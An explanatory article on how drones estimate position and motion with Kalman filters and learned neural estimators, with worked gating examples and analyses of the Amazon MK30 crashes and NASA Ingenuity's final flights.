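# Safety risks of learned state estimation in drones

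## How a drone estimates its position and motion, and where learned models come in

An uncrewed aircraft, or drone, steers using a state estimate, which consists of its computed position, velocity and attitude (its orientation in roll, pitch and yaw), with a measure of their uncertainty. The flight computer updates this estimate many times a second from sensors that are imperfect in different ways. Engineers have traditionally written the whole computation by hand, using the physics of flight and bench measurements of the sensors. Researchers now train neural networks to do parts of it, hoping the networks will capture effects nobody has modelled. A learned estimator is any estimator in which a network supplies a measurement, a motion model, an uncertainty or the whole estimate.

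Wrong estimates were a hazard before drones used neural networks, because every downstream component acts on the estimate and has no access to the true position. If the estimate is two metres east of the drone's true position, a drone set to hold its position will hover steadily two metres west of the right spot, with no visible sign of a fault.

### From sensor reading to motor command

The flight computer uses the inertial measurement unit (IMU) to update its estimate from one moment to the next. The IMU contains gyroscopes, which measure rotation rate, and accelerometers. The flight computer adds up the rotation rates to get the attitude, which it uses to convert the measured accelerations into north, east and down components. It then removes gravity, adds up the accelerations to get velocity, and adds up the velocities to get position. According to *Extended Kalman Filter Navigation Overview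 and Tuning*, a guide to an early filter of the open-source autopilot ArduPilot, the errors in this process become too large after a few seconds. For example, an attitude error of one degree makes about 0.17 m/s² of gravity appear as horizontal acceleration, which alone produces 8.6 m of position error after ten seconds.

The other sensors exist to stop this drift:

- Satellite navigation (GNSS, of which GPS is one system) gives position and velocity. PX4, another widely used open-source autopilot, lists 0.8 m as a typical horizontal standard deviation for a standard receiver, and by default does not use data from a receiver that reports 3 m or more.
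- A barometer gives height from air pressure, though airflow around the body, changing weather and the sensor's own temperature all shift the reading.
- A magnetometer gives heading, until a strong electric current runs close to it.
- A camera shows motion as change between images. Combining those images with IMU readings is called visual-inertial odometry (VIO).
- A lidar measures distance by laser, either straight down to the ground or in a sweep across the surroundings.

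PX4's filter combines such readings into 24 numbers, including the drone's attitude, velocity and position, the IMU's offsets, the local magnetic field and the wind.

*Reverse Engineering and Control-Aware Security Analysis of the ArduPilot UAV Framework* (Konapalli, Ben Othmane and colleagues, 2026) traces how ArduPilot uses its estimate. A planned path or a pilot's command supplies a target position. One controller compares the target with the estimated position 50 times a second and outputs a target velocity. A second controller compares the target velocity with the estimated velocity 100 times a second and outputs an acceleration. Two more controllers, each running 400 times a second, turn the acceleration into a lean angle and a rotation rate, which determine the motor commands. Engineers designed every stage by hand, including the estimator.

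The drone also uses the estimate to make fault decisions, judging whether a sensor, a motor or the phase of flight has changed and acting on the result. One such decision is which copy of the estimator to use. PX4 can run a copy of its filter for each pairing of an IMU with a magnetometer, and a selector uses the copy whose data agree best. Two IMUs and two magnetometers make four copies. ArduPilot's *Extended Kalman Filter (EKF)* describes a similar scheme with one copy per IMU. Running several copies catches a stuck gyroscope but does much less against a false satellite position, because PX4 uses one GNSS receiver and one barometer at a time, and all its copies share them. A single bad reading from either can therefore reach every copy. This is a common-cause failure, in which one cause disables several supposedly independent components together.

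### The extended Kalman filter, step by step

Both autopilots use an extended Kalman filter (EKF), which predicts the state from a motion model and corrects it with each measurement. *Learned Memory Attenuation in Sage-Husa Kalman Filters for Robust UAV State Estimation* (Majewski and Żugaj, 2026) describes one cycle of the standard form as follows.

1. The filter moves the old estimate forward through the motion model f, so that x̂ = f(x̂_old). It also moves the covariance forward, as P = F·P_old·Fᵀ + Q. The covariance P is the matrix that states the size and direction of the expected error. F holds the derivatives of f, and Q is the uncertainty that the prediction step adds.
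2. A measurement z arrives. The sensor model, which is the filter's assumption about how a reading relates to the true state and how large its errors are, gives the reading to expect, h(x̂). The innovation is the difference between the two, ν = z − h(x̂), and the filter expects it to have the variance S = H·P·Hᵀ + R. Here H holds the derivatives of h, and R is the assumed variance of the measurement error.
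3. The filter computes the gain, K = P·Hᵀ·S⁻¹, which sets how far the measurement may move the estimate.
4. It corrects the estimate to x̂ + K·ν and shrinks the covariance to (I − K·H)·P.

For a single quantity that a sensor measures directly, the gain reduces to K = P/(P + R), where P is the predicted variance and R is the measurement noise variance. The filter nearly copies the measurement when P is much larger than R (K near 1) and nearly ignores it when P is much smaller (K near 0). With many quantities, the covariance also records how their errors are correlated. A GNSS position can therefore correct the velocity, angles and gyroscope offsets as well, according to ArduPilot. Through the same mechanism, a false position can tilt the estimated attitude.

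Before step 4, the filter applies an innovation gate, a test that rejects a measurement whose innovation is too large for the stated uncertainty. In ArduPilot, a gate setting of 3 means that the filter discards anything beyond three standard deviations. In one dimension, the filter accepts a measurement only if the normalised square of the innovation, ν²/(P + R), is at most 9.

Suppose a drone's predicted position is exactly right, with a stated variance of 1 m², and the next reading is wrong by 3 m. The reading's effect depends on the variance that the sensor model assigns to it. The last row assumes that the following reading is exactly right and that the prediction adds no uncertainty between the two readings.

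| | Stated measurement variance 1 m² | Stated measurement variance 0.1 m² |
|---|---|---|
| Gain K | 0.50 | 0.91 |
| Shift of the estimate | 1.5 m | 2.7 m |
| Normalised square (limit 9) | 4.5, accepted | 8.2, accepted |
| Stated standard deviation afterwards | 0.71 m | 0.30 m |
| Normalised square of the next, correct reading | 1.5, accepted | 39, rejected |

The filter accepts both false readings. The overconfident sensor model does more harm because it moves the estimate almost all the way to the false reading and leaves the filter with a stated error of 0.30 m when the real error is nine times that. The filter then rejects the correct reading that would have fixed the estimate. To accept it, the filter would need about 0.64 m² of added prediction variance between the false reading and the correct one.

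The gate does limit how far one reading can shift the estimate. An accepted innovation is at most 3√(P + R), so the shift is at most 3P/√(P + R), which never exceeds three times the prediction's stated standard deviation, whatever the value of R. This limit is useful only while P is accurate, and it applies to each reading separately. It is therefore much weaker than a protection level, a computed bound that the position error should exceed only with a stated, very small probability.

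ArduPilot logs a test ratio for each sensor, and a value above 1 means the filter rejected the reading. ArduPilot's *EKF2 Estimation System* gives values below 0.3 as typical in flight with good sensors. The two false readings above would have ratios between 0.3 and 1, so the filter would accept them, but an engineer who read the log afterwards could notice them.

### What the innovation reveals, and what it hides

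A gate looks for sudden disagreement, and many sensor errors are gradual. Take a stationary drone whose filter estimates position only, with a fixed gain K, and a position sensor whose error grows by a metres with every update. Each innovation follows from the one before:

ν_next = a + (1 − K)·ν

At each update, the sensor's reading drifts by another a, and the filter has already closed a fraction K of the previous gap between the reading and its prediction. The gap therefore settles at ν = a/K. The position error after n updates is about n·a − a·(1 − K)/K, which grows without limit.

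With a = 0.1 m and K = 0.5, the steady innovation is 0.2 m. The gate in the first column of the example is 4.2 m, so it never triggers, and after 100 updates the estimate is 9.9 m off. Tightening the gate to 0.2 m would reject almost nine in ten correct readings, given the ordinary noise in that example. Averaging successive innovations works better but is slow. If they are independent, it takes about 450 of them before an average of 0.2 m is three standard deviations from zero, and by then the estimate is 45 m off.

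A filter that also estimates velocity can do worse. A position error that grows at a steady rate looks exactly like motion at constant velocity. Such motion involves no acceleration, so the IMU readings are consistent with it. The filter includes the drift in its velocity estimate, and the innovation shrinks towards zero. Only another source of position or velocity that does not share the error can reveal it.

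The same reasoning separates the main classes of error by the trace that each one leaves.

Random noise makes innovations scatter around zero with the expected variance S. *Unscented KalmanNet* (Ko and Shafieezadeh, 2026) uses the general form of the normalised square, νᵀ·S⁻¹·ν, whose average should equal the number of measured quantities. A drone can compute this in flight because it doesn't require the true state. Even a perfect filter with a three-sigma gate will reject about one good reading in 370.

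A constant sensor bias soon disappears from the innovations because the estimate absorbs it. If a sensor jumps by 3 m and the gain is 0.5, the innovations are 3, 1.5 and 0.75 m, and within a few updates the estimate contains nearly all of the error. Filters address this by estimating the bias as another unknown, which requires a reference. PX4 uses GNSS height as the reference for the barometer's drift. This is sensible in normal flight, but an error in GNSS height can enter the barometer correction, making the two height sensors less independent than they appear.

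A wrong sensor model can cause errors in the filter even when the sensor works perfectly. If the real measurement variance is 1 m², the stated one is 0.1 m², and the filter's predicted variance P is 1 m², then the squared difference between measurement and prediction, divided by its expected variance, averages 1.8 instead of 1. This is a failure of calibration, the agreement between stated uncertainty and actual errors, and detecting it takes many readings. The model can also have the wrong timing. PX4 buffers IMU data to match each late measurement to the right moment, using a delay that the user sets for each sensor. If that delay is wrong by 0.1 s, a drone flying at 10 m/s gets a position error of one metre along its path. Wrong assumptions about the terrain can also cause errors. When a drone climbs a hillside at constant height above the slope, the range finder correctly measures no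 change and the accelerometers correctly measure a climb. A filter that assumes flat ground finds the two inconsistent and rejects the range finder.

When measurements are missing, the filter has no innovation with which to correct its prediction. P grows with each prediction, and so do the gain and the gate. If the predicted variance grows to 25 m² during an outage and the measurement variance is 1 m², the gate accepts readings up to 15 m from the prediction. The gain is 0.96, so the filter moves its estimate 96% of the way to the first reading it accepts. This is the right response to a good reading, but it also means that a bad reading does the most harm just after an outage.

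With tampering, the error may have whatever shape suits the person who causes it. Zhang, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Tradeoffs in Robust State Estimation*, calculated the worst that a disturbance of limited total size ε can do to a Kalman filter. They write the filter as a matrix L that turns the collected measurements Y into an estimate of the state x. The worst disturbance raises the expected squared error by at least

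2ε·E‖Lᵀ(x − L·Y)‖ + ε²·λ_min

and by at most the same expression with λ_max, where λ_min and λ_max are the smallest and largest eigenvalues of LᵀL. The first term accounts for the difference between malice and bad luck. Independent random noise pushes the estimate towards the truth as often as away from it, so on average it contributes only in proportion to ε². A disturbance that always pushes in the direction of the existing error adds a term proportional to ε itself, which for small disturbances is far larger. The calculation assumes an adversary who knows the true state and the noise, so it is an upper limit on what a real one could do.

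Zhang and colleagues also found that the penalty for robustness is largest where the measurements carry little information about the state, because a filter then needs high gains to extract that information. Their result concerns linear systems with constant matrices, but a drone's measurements also sometimes carry little information about part of its state. For example, according to PX4's documentation, a drone can determine its true heading from GNSS only while it accelerates.

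Across all these classes, an innovation shows that prediction and measurement disagree, but not which is wrong. In PX4's example, vibration corrupts the IMU data, the predicted height drifts, and the filter rejects the barometer even though the barometer was right. Autopilots therefore do not let the filter reject a sensor indefinitely. If the range finder on the hillside is the only active height source, PX4 resets the height to match it after five seconds. If other height sources are active, PX4 declares the range finder faulty. For GNSS, the default setting treats the signal as generally reliable and resets the estimate to it when no other position source is in use. PX4 warns that if GNSS is switched on mid-flight under this setting and its data are faulty, the estimate moves to the faulty position. An alternative setting avoids such resets while other position or velocity sources remain,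 but it may reject a good signal after the estimate has drifted for a long time.

### Four places for a neural network

A network can act as a sensor. It takes camera images or a stretch of IMU readings and outputs a position, velocity or displacement, which the filter treats as one more measurement. The autopilot doesn't need to be redesigned for this. PX4, for example, already accepts position, velocity and orientation from an external vision system, and takes their uncertainty from either a covariance sent with each message or a fixed parameter. If the parameter is used, an estimate from a blurred image gets the same weight as one from a sharp image. If the network sends its own covariance, that covariance sets both the gain and the gate, so overconfidence has the same effect as the stated variance of 0.1 m² in the worked example.

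Second, a network can replace or correct the motion model f. An error in the network's output shifts the prediction, which changes the innovations of every sensor that measures the affected quantity. Correct sensors then start to look wrong, as they do under vibration.

Third, a network can supply the uncertainties Q and R. Majewski and Żugaj kept the whole EKF, which re-estimates its noise from recent innovations, in one dimension as R_new = (1 − d)·R_old + d·(ν² − P). The network only chooses d, the speed of adaptation, separately for each channel. A hand-set d is a compromise, because a fast filter overreacts to outliers and a slow one lags behind real changes. Training cannot fully remove the difficulty of choosing d, because a burst of large innovations can have two causes that require opposite responses. The sensor may have become noisier, in which case the gain should fall, or the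 drone may be manoeuvring in a way the model missed, in which case it should rise. A slow error of the a/K kind produces no burst, so the innovations give the network no basis for lowering the sensor's weight.

They tested the filter only on recorded flights of a small quadrotor, so no drone flew on its output. Three ten-second circles were held back from training. During a two-second loss of position data, the average position error over the circle was 0.46 m, against 3.24 m for a plain EKF. In normal conditions it was 0.09 m against 0.54 m. Part of that gap comes from the test setup. They added noise to the position data with a standard deviation of up to 1 m and occasional outliers of around 5 m, but set the EKF's variance for that data to a fixed 0.05 m², a standard deviation of 0.22 m. An engineer who knew the noise would not have tuned the EKF that way. The result is good evidence that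 a learned filter can recover from a wrong sensor model, but weaker evidence that it beats a well-tuned EKF.

*KalmanNet* (Revach, Shlezinger and colleagues, 2021) goes further and has a recurrent network, one that carries a memory from step to step, compute the Kalman filter's gain. The filter keeps its hand-written models of motion and measurement, and the network learns from data how strongly to correct the estimate. In the paper's simulations, KalmanNet outperformed classical filters when the models were wrong, and when they were right but nonlinear. Ko and Shafieezadeh note that the original version keeps no covariance P. Without P, the filter can't compute S, which a standard innovation gate divides by.

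Ko and Shafieezadeh showed how much error this can cause in a simulated radar-tracking task, in which one reading in ten carried a large false offset. On clean readings, KalmanNet's position error was 53 m, compared with 90 m for an unscented Kalman filter (UKF). The UKF is a relative of the EKF that passes sample points through the model instead of using derivatives. On corrupted readings, KalmanNet's error rose to 355 m, while the UKF's rose only to 115 m. Converting the raw radar reading directly into a position, with no filter, gives almost the same error as KalmanNet, so KalmanNet was in effect reproducing the sensor reading. The UKF had no gate in this comparison; its covariance alone limited the corrections.

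Their alternative puts two small networks inside a UKF. One scales Q and R, and the other adds a limited correction to the computed gain. Before training, neither changes the filter. Its error was 74 m on clean readings and 93 m on corrupted ones, so it was somewhat less accurate than KalmanNet in good conditions but much better in bad ones. It also reports a covariance. On eleven recorded drone flights, each tested with a version trained on the other ten, its 95% regions contained the true state 91% of the time. The limits on the networks are still loose. The first can scale each variance from one tenth to fifty times its hand-set value. For P = R = 1 m², that allows any gain from 0.91 down to 0.02, and the upper end is the overconfident column of the worked example.

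The evidence on how KalmanNet performs outside its training data is mixed. Majewski and Żugaj trained their own version of it on one chaotic mathematical system and tested it on another, where its average error rose from 0.69 to 29.8. Their filter's error stayed near 0.5, and the EKF's rose from 0.65 to 2.9. They left KalmanNet out of their flight tests because they thought it would probably diverge. Ko and Shafieezadeh ran it on recorded drone flights, and it did not diverge. Its mean position error was 0.51 m, slightly better than the UKF's 0.55 m. However, the two flight set-ups differ greatly, with six state variables in one and nineteen in the other, and the successful test used similar flights for training and testing. On present evidence, KalmanNet works on flights that resemble its training data, but it has not been shown to work on others.

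In the fourth arrangement, the network produces the whole estimate, taking in raw sensor data and outputting position, velocity or attitude. There is no explicit prediction to compare with the measurement, so there is no innovation to log or gate. If the network also outputs an uncertainty, that uncertainty comes from the same training as the estimate. Any check during flight then has to come from outside the network, either from a second estimator that uses different sensors or from a physical limit on the output.

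## Two crashes caused by wrong estimates: Amazon's MK30 and NASA's Ingenuity

On 16 December 2024, two of Amazon's MK30 delivery drones shut off their motors in mid-air because their software had calculated from a false altitude that they were on the ground. Eleven months earlier, NASA's Mars helicopter Ingenuity broke its rotor blades in a hard landing, most likely because its navigation system could no longer measure its sideways speed. No public evidence shows that a neural network produced either of the failed estimates. But both accidents show how an estimation error can cause a crash, and the same error from a neural network would affect the aircraft in the same way.

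### The MK30 crashes at Pendleton

The MK30 takes off vertically on six propellers, cruises like an aeroplane and drops packages from about 13 feet (4 m). Bloomberg reconstructed the crashes partly from documents of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates aviation accidents in the United States. Claims Journal reprinted Bloomberg's report as *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025).

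Shortly before 10 a.m., at Amazon's test range in Pendleton, Oregon, the first MK30 dropped a package at a dummy house, flew back to an asphalt pad and began its landing sequence. At 217 feet (66 m) it cut power to all six propellers. Four minutes later a second MK30 also cut power to its propellers, at 183 feet (56 m) above the taxiway. Without air resistance, a fall from 66 m takes 3.7 seconds and ends at about 130 km/h.

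RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30*, an unofficial copy of the NTSB's record WPR25LA063, gives the probable cause as "an improper altitude indication from a recent software update", which led to a loss of engine power in flight. It lists no injuries. The altitude error led to the power loss because the drones "erroneously determined they had touched down", the NTSB told the New York Post in a statement quoted in DroneDJ's *Amazon delivery drones crashed after mistaking rain for ground* (2025). Stopping the motors is the right action for a drone that has landed, since spinning propellers can injure people and tip the aircraft over. The mistake was in the fault decision, here the judgement that the flight had reached its last phase.

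Amazon has not published how the false altitude reached the landing logic, and an ordinary filter should have made that difficult. If the reading was close to zero when the drone was at 66 m, the innovation was about 66 m. A three-sigma gate accepts that only if the filter predicts an innovation standard deviation of at least 22 m. At least three faults could explain what happened, and each would need a different repair. The landing logic may have read the sensor directly, bypassing the filter. The filter may instead have rejected the sensor for a while and then reset its height to match, as PX4 does when a range finder is the only active height source. Or the reading may have drifted down slowly enough for each change to pass the gate.

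### Whether rain caused the false altitude

According to Bloomberg, rain interfered with the lidar the drone used to measure its height. It reported that both drones were flying through light rain, and that the NTSB had found the sensors more susceptible to rain after the software update. DroneDJ adds that the update had raised the lidar's sensitivity. This mechanism is plausible because a lidar times the return of a laser pulse, so a reflection from a raindrop just below the drone comes back almost at once and looks like ground at very short range. A more sensitive receiver registers more of these faint reflections.

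However, according to FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas*, the NTSB's final report found no rain in the area that day. FLYING gives this in one sentence, without the weather observations behind it. Neither rain nor lidar appears in the probable cause. RecallCheck lists the weather as visual meteorological conditions, but that category is based on visibility and distance from cloud, so it doesn't rule out light rain.

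We can only guess how to reconcile the two accounts. The rain explanation may have started with Amazon. Bloomberg had already reported in January 2025, according to GeekWire, that the company had traced the crashes to a software issue related to light rain. The NTSB may have repeated this explanation in its working documents, then dropped it from the final report. Or a light shower may have crossed the test range without reaching the nearest weather station.

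Amazon found in Arizona that airborne dust could interfere with the readings of an altitude sensor on the MK30. This gives the rain theory some indirect support, but it doesn't show that any rain fell at Pendleton. A final report should normally outweigh earlier documents, so rain is an unconfirmed trigger. The NTSB's own statements support the rest of the sequence, from the new software to the false landing.

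The right fix depends on whether rain triggered the fault. If it did, test flights in rain should have exposed the fault, and better filtering of raindrop reflections might remove it. If the air was dry, the new software could produce a false altitude in ordinary weather, and a fix aimed at rain would not remove the fault.

### The landing check that the MK30 lacked

Amazon's previous model, the MK27, had a lidar and two squat switches, which are metal prongs under the body that push in under the aircraft's weight. A person familiar with the design told Bloomberg that the MK27 confirmed a landing only if two of these three sensors agreed. Under that rule, a false lidar reading in mid-air would not stop the motors, because neither switch would be pushed in. The drone could also detect a real landing if one switch failed to push in.

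If each sensor falsely indicated a landing on one flight in 1,000, independently of the others, two of the three would do so on the same flight only about once in 333,000 flights. That figure depends heavily on the assumption of independence. Dirt or ice could jam both switches, a common-cause failure, and the switches would then outvote a correct lidar.

Amazon left the switches off the MK30 and has not explained why. One of Bloomberg's sources suggested that the reason was a change in how the company delivers. Amazon designed the MK27 so that it could land in customers' back gardens, whereas the MK30 drops its package from the air. The MK30 therefore doesn't have to land on unfamiliar ground to deliver, but it still lands at its base after each delivery and has to determine when to stop its motors.

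Three people familiar with the crashes told Bloomberg that the missing switches might have prevented them. Amazon spokesperson Kate Kudrna called the reporting misleading and said it was irresponsible to assume that replacing one system with another would have prevented a past accident. According to Claims Journal, she also said that Amazon had found ways to replicate the removed sensors, that the MK30 was safer than its predecessor, and that regulators had reviewed and validated the design.

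Amazon has a point, because the two-of-three rule rests on one anonymous source and nobody has published a test of an MK30 with switches. But Kudrna also said that Amazon now uses multiple sensor inputs, so an errant lidar reading can no longer cause an accident. The switches had given the MK27 the same protection. The change is evidence that in December a single sensor could stop the motors.

The MK30 had other redundancy. Amazon describes a separate computer that monitors the primary flight control algorithm and can transfer control to a backup controller when it detects an anomaly. This protects against a miscalculation by the primary computer, but not against a false altitude sent to both computers, because both would correctly calculate from it that the drone had landed and should stop its motors. Amazon has not disclosed whether the two share an altitude source.

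### What Amazon changed, and what may have been learned

Amazon paused its commercial deliveries on 17 January 2025 to change the drone's software. It told GeekWire that the Pendleton crashes were "not the primary reason", and later named the dust in Arizona as the concern. On 12 March, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approved a demonstration test plan that "validates numerous software updates", including updates to the altitude sensing, according to the FAA's description in FLYING's *Amazon Drone Delivery is Back in Action*. DroneDJ describes the decision more broadly, as approval of new altitude-sensing systems.

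Amazon said it had evaluated the changes in more than 5,000 test flights. Its staff simulated failures of motors, speed controllers, propellers and the primary flight computer at different points of a mission. FLYING's list of tests does not include giving a false altitude to an otherwise healthy drone, the fault that brought down the two aircraft, though Amazon may have run such tests without publicising them. Even 5,000 flights without a failure would show, with 95% confidence, only that the failure rate is below about one in 1,700 flights, and Amazon aims to make 500 million drone deliveries a year by 2030.

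Amazon says the MK30's perception system uses machine learning to identify people, animals, obstacles and other aircraft. It has not said whether any learned model processed the lidar data or was used in the landing decision, and neither the NTSB's probable cause nor Bloomberg's sources mention one. OECD's *Amazon Drone Incident* (2025), an entry in its AI incident monitor, attributes the crashes to an "AI malfunction", but software generated that summary from news coverage, so it is not evidence that a neural network failed.

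Later MK30 collisions are evidence about obstacle detection. In October 2025, two of the drones hit the same crane boom in Tolleson, Arizona, and in November another clipped an internet cable in Waco, Texas, as it climbed away from a delivery. The first drone to hit the crane last broadcast an altitude of about 200 feet, which FLYING gives as the planned height for the flight. That figure doesn't suggest a wrong state estimate, although a broadcast altitude is itself the drone's own measurement. A drone can know its position exactly and still hit a crane it hasn't detected, so these collisions don't show whether Amazon has repaired the altitude fault.

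### Ingenuity's sixth flight

Ingenuity had to fly without a pilot because radio signals take several minutes to travel between Earth and Mars. It also had no satellite navigation. Its estimator was a form of VIO with an altimeter added. According to *The Ingenuity Mars Helicopter Specified and Analyzed* (2025), a Kalman filter combined data from the IMU, the altimeter and a vision system. Engineers designed the vision algorithm for the mission, and the published descriptions mention no neural network.

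Håvard Grip, Ingenuity's chief pilot, explains the vision step in NASA's *Surviving an In-Flight Anomaly*. A camera pointing straight down took 30 images a second. For each image, the algorithm used the timestamp to predict where rocks, sand ripples and other features from earlier images should appear, then compared the prediction with their actual positions. The filter used the difference, called an innovation, to correct its estimates of position, velocity and attitude.

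On 22 May 2021 Ingenuity climbed to 10 m and began a planned 215 m route. About 54 seconds into the flight, a glitch in image delivery lost a single frame, and every later image arrived with a wrong timestamp. The lost frame alone would have been harmless, since the filter would only have had to rely on the IMU for another thirtieth of a second. But the wrong timestamps made the algorithm compare each image with a prediction for the wrong moment, so the filter kept correcting for errors that did not exist. The helicopter began to tilt back and forth, rolling and pitching by more than 20 degrees, with spikes in power consumption.

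NASA's account does not give the size of the timing error. If it was one frame, the features would have been about 13 cm from their predicted places on the ground at the planned speed of 4 m/s. A rotation of 20 degrees per second would have added as much as 12 cm at a height of 10 m. An innovation that small is easy to mistake for ordinary tracking error, and the filter received 30 of them a second. The mismatch also grows with the helicopter's motion. When the controller tilted the aircraft to correct an error that did not exist, the tilting created a new one. This probably explains why the oscillation continued for the rest of the flight.

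Ingenuity landed safely within about 5 m of its target. Grip credits two design decisions. The engineers had given the control system enough stability margin to tolerate large errors, including errors in timing. They had also programmed it to ignore the camera during the last part of the descent, so that a late correction could not disturb the landing. Once the estimate relied on the IMU without the wrongly timestamped images, the oscillation ended and the helicopter levelled out.

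### The last three flights

NASA planned for Ingenuity to make up to five flights over 30 days, but it made 72 over almost three years. NASA JPL's *NASA Performs First Aircraft Accident Investigation on Another World* (2024) explains that the helicopter's designers built its vision system for pebbly, flat ground, while the last flights took place over steep sand ripples with few visible features.

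Ingenuity's estimator assumed that the ground was flat. It needed the distance to features on the ground to convert their movement across the camera image into a speed. If the features are 10% farther away than the estimator assumes, it underestimates the speed by about 9%. *Structure-Invariant Range-Visual-Inertial Odometry* (2024), which concerns navigation for a larger Mars helicopter that could explore cliffs and craters, confirms that the Mars 2020 system made this assumption.

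Travis Brown, Ingenuity's chief engineer, said at a briefing covered by SpaceNews that the navigation system was "starting to struggle" on flight 70, though still within the range of past experience. On flight 71 the problem triggered an emergency landing. The helicopter touched down moving sideways at about 2.5 m/s, five times the speed its designers had allowed for, then bounced and ploughed through the sand. It did not appear to be damaged. The team planned flight 72, which became the final flight, as a short vertical hop to check the aircraft's systems and photograph the surroundings.

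| Time on flight 72 (18 January 2024) | Event |
|---|---|
| After take-off | Ingenuity climbs to 12 m, hovers and takes pictures |
| 19 s | It begins its descent |
| About 20 s | The navigation system can no longer find enough surface features to track |
| 32 s | The helicopter is on the ground and communications have stopped |
| The next day | The team regains contact |
| Six days after the flight | Images reveal severe damage to the rotor blades |

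The navigation system therefore had too few features for about 12 seconds, almost the whole descent. In that time, a small attitude error is enough to spoil a landing. On Mars, where gravity is 3.7 m/s², an error of one degree adds 0.065 m/s² of false horizontal acceleration. Over 12 seconds that becomes a velocity error of 0.8 m/s, above the 0.5 m/s landing limit implied by the figures for flight 71. The margin had been small even when the vision system worked. *Profiling Near-Surface Winds on Mars Using Attitude Data from Mars 2020 Ingenuity* (2024) cites tests in which the velocity estimate drifted by up to 0.4 m/s after 200 seconds of flight.

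The controller could only remove the sideways speed that appeared in the estimate. In the scenario investigators consider most likely, Ingenuity hit the slope of a sand ripple at high horizontal speed, and the impact made it pitch and roll suddenly. This bent the fast-spinning blades beyond their design limits, and all four snapped about a third of the way from the tip. The damaged rotor then vibrated so strongly that the rest of one blade tore off at the root, and the resulting demand for power cut off communications.

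Telemetry shows that the system ran out of features, but investigators inferred the high touchdown speed from photographs of the disturbed sand and gave no figure for it. Grip called the root cause "degraded navigation due to visually bland terrain", with steep local slopes as a possible contributor, but said that several scenarios fit the data. The team first believed the blades had struck the ground, but dropped that idea because all four had broken at a similar point. It could not rule out that fatigue, or unseen damage from flight 71, had broken the blades just before touchdown. If damage from flight 71 was responsible, poor navigation still contributed, but during that earlier flight. Poor navigation would have played a smaller role if the cause was fatigue from three years of flying.

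### A false decision and a wrong path

The MK30's altitude estimate fed a yes-or-no decision about whether to stop the motors. A false altitude near zero stopped all six at once, leaving the drone under four seconds to detect the error, whereas a false altitude of 20 m might have caused only a clumsy approach. Ingenuity's velocity error had no such threshold. It directly caused sideways movement, and larger errors did more harm. On flight 71 the helicopter apparently survived five times the sideways speed its designers had allowed for.

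A landing decision needs evidence from a second, different sensor, such as a squat switch or a barometer. If the MK30 was at 66 m, the air pressure around it was about 8 hPa lower than on the ground, which an ordinary barometer can easily measure. A second sensor of the same kind would have helped Ingenuity much less, because another camera pointed at the same bare sand would have had just as little to track. Ingenuity needed a way to measure speed that doesn't depend on surface texture, or landing gear and rotors that could survive a faster touchdown.

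Flight 71 also exposed a weakness in responding to bad navigation with an emergency landing. The helicopter correctly detected that its vision system was in trouble, and landed. But landing needed an accurate velocity estimate more than any other part of the flight, and the failing vision system supplied that estimate. The next flight depended on the same system, because the team had to fly over similar ground again to find out where the helicopter was.

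Both accidents happened without an attacker. Ingenuity's estimator relied on correct timestamps, which it didn't have on flight 6, and on flat, textured ground, which it didn't have on flight 72. The MK30's software treated a near-zero altitude as proof of a landing, even though an update had made that altitude unreliable.

Ingenuity's hand-designed system had one advantage over many learned ones. Its feature tracker counted the features it found, so the system could detect when it had too few, and engineers could see this in the telemetry afterwards. A network trained to output a velocity for every image would output one even over bare sand. To signal the problem, it would also have to output a large uncertainty on ground unlike any in its training data.

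## Learned inertial odometry and the uncertainty it reports

Learned inertial odometry estimates motion without a camera, so it is unaffected by darkness, motion blur or featureless ground like the sand beneath Ingenuity. A neural network takes in up to a second of IMU readings, usually along with rotor or thrust data on drones, and estimates how far or how fast the aircraft has moved. A hand-written extended Kalman filter uses this estimate as a sensor measurement, and in many versions the network also supplies the measurement's covariance.

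### From a second of readings to a correction

An IMU gives the same readings at rest and in steady, straight motion, so its readings don't directly show speed. A network can recover speed only from regularities in how people or machines move, such as the rhythm of a walker's stride or the way a drone must lean against air resistance to fly fast. Its output is therefore an informed guess based on the motions in its training data.

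Liu, Caruso and colleagues (2020), in *TLIO*, developed a version for pedestrians wearing a headset, and the drone versions follow the same pattern. One cycle works like this:

1. The filter updates its attitude, velocity and position from each IMU reading. It also keeps copies of its recent positions and attitudes.
2. The last second of readings, 200 samples, goes into the network. The filter first rotates them so that gravity points straight down.
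3. The network outputs a displacement in three dimensions and a standard deviation for each axis.
4. The filter calculates the displacement between its own positions at the start and end of that second. The difference between this and the network's displacement is the innovation.
5. A gate discards the network's output if the normalised square of the innovation exceeds 11.345, which should happen once in 100 times by chance. Otherwise the filter corrects its estimate.

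The cycle repeats 20 times a second.

The filter's equations assume that its prediction and the network's measurement have independent errors, but both are computed from the same IMU readings. A biased accelerometer can push both in the same direction, so that the innovation stays small even though both are wrong. Liu and colleagues made the network less sensitive to such errors by adding artificial biases to the training data and tilting the assumed direction of gravity by up to 5 degrees.

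The windows also overlap. Each lasts one second and a new one starts every 0.05 seconds, so neighbouring windows share 95% of their readings and tend to have similar errors. A filter that treats 20 such outputs as independent will underestimate the variance of their average, taking it to be a twentieth of a single output's variance when averaging has hardly reduced the real error. Liu and colleagues compensated by multiplying the network's covariance by ten, a factor they set by hand.

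### What the loss function rewards

Nobody can measure the true uncertainty of a single output, so there is no direct target for training a covariance. The usual solution is the Gaussian negative log-likelihood loss. For an error e and a stated covariance Σ, and leaving out a constant, it is

L = ½·ln det Σ + ½·eᵀ·Σ⁻¹·e

or, for a single axis with standard deviation σ,

L = ½·ln σ² + ½·e²/σ²

The first term rewards a small variance, while the second penalises errors that are large compared with the predicted variance. The loss is lowest when σ² = e². Since the network can't determine its error on a particular window, it minimises the expected loss by outputting the average squared error for windows that look similar.

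If the error is 0.1 m, a stated standard deviation of 0.1 m gives a loss of −1.8. Stating 1 m raises the loss to about 0, and stating 0.01 m raises it to 45. Understating the uncertainty tenfold therefore raises the loss far more than overstating it tenfold.

Networks trained this way can still be overconfident. The loss includes only errors on the training data, and errors on new flights are usually larger. The reported variance will grow to match these errors only if the network has learned to associate the new readings with larger errors.

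The loss can also make it harder for the network to learn the displacement itself. The gradient of the loss with respect to the estimate is proportional to e/σ², so for the same error, a window with a stated standard deviation of 1 m has a hundredth of the influence of one with 0.1 m. Early in training, a network can lower its loss by giving hard windows a large variance instead of learning to estimate them. This may be why Liu and colleagues found that training did not converge when they used this loss from the start. They trained on the mean squared error for ten passes through the data before switching to it.

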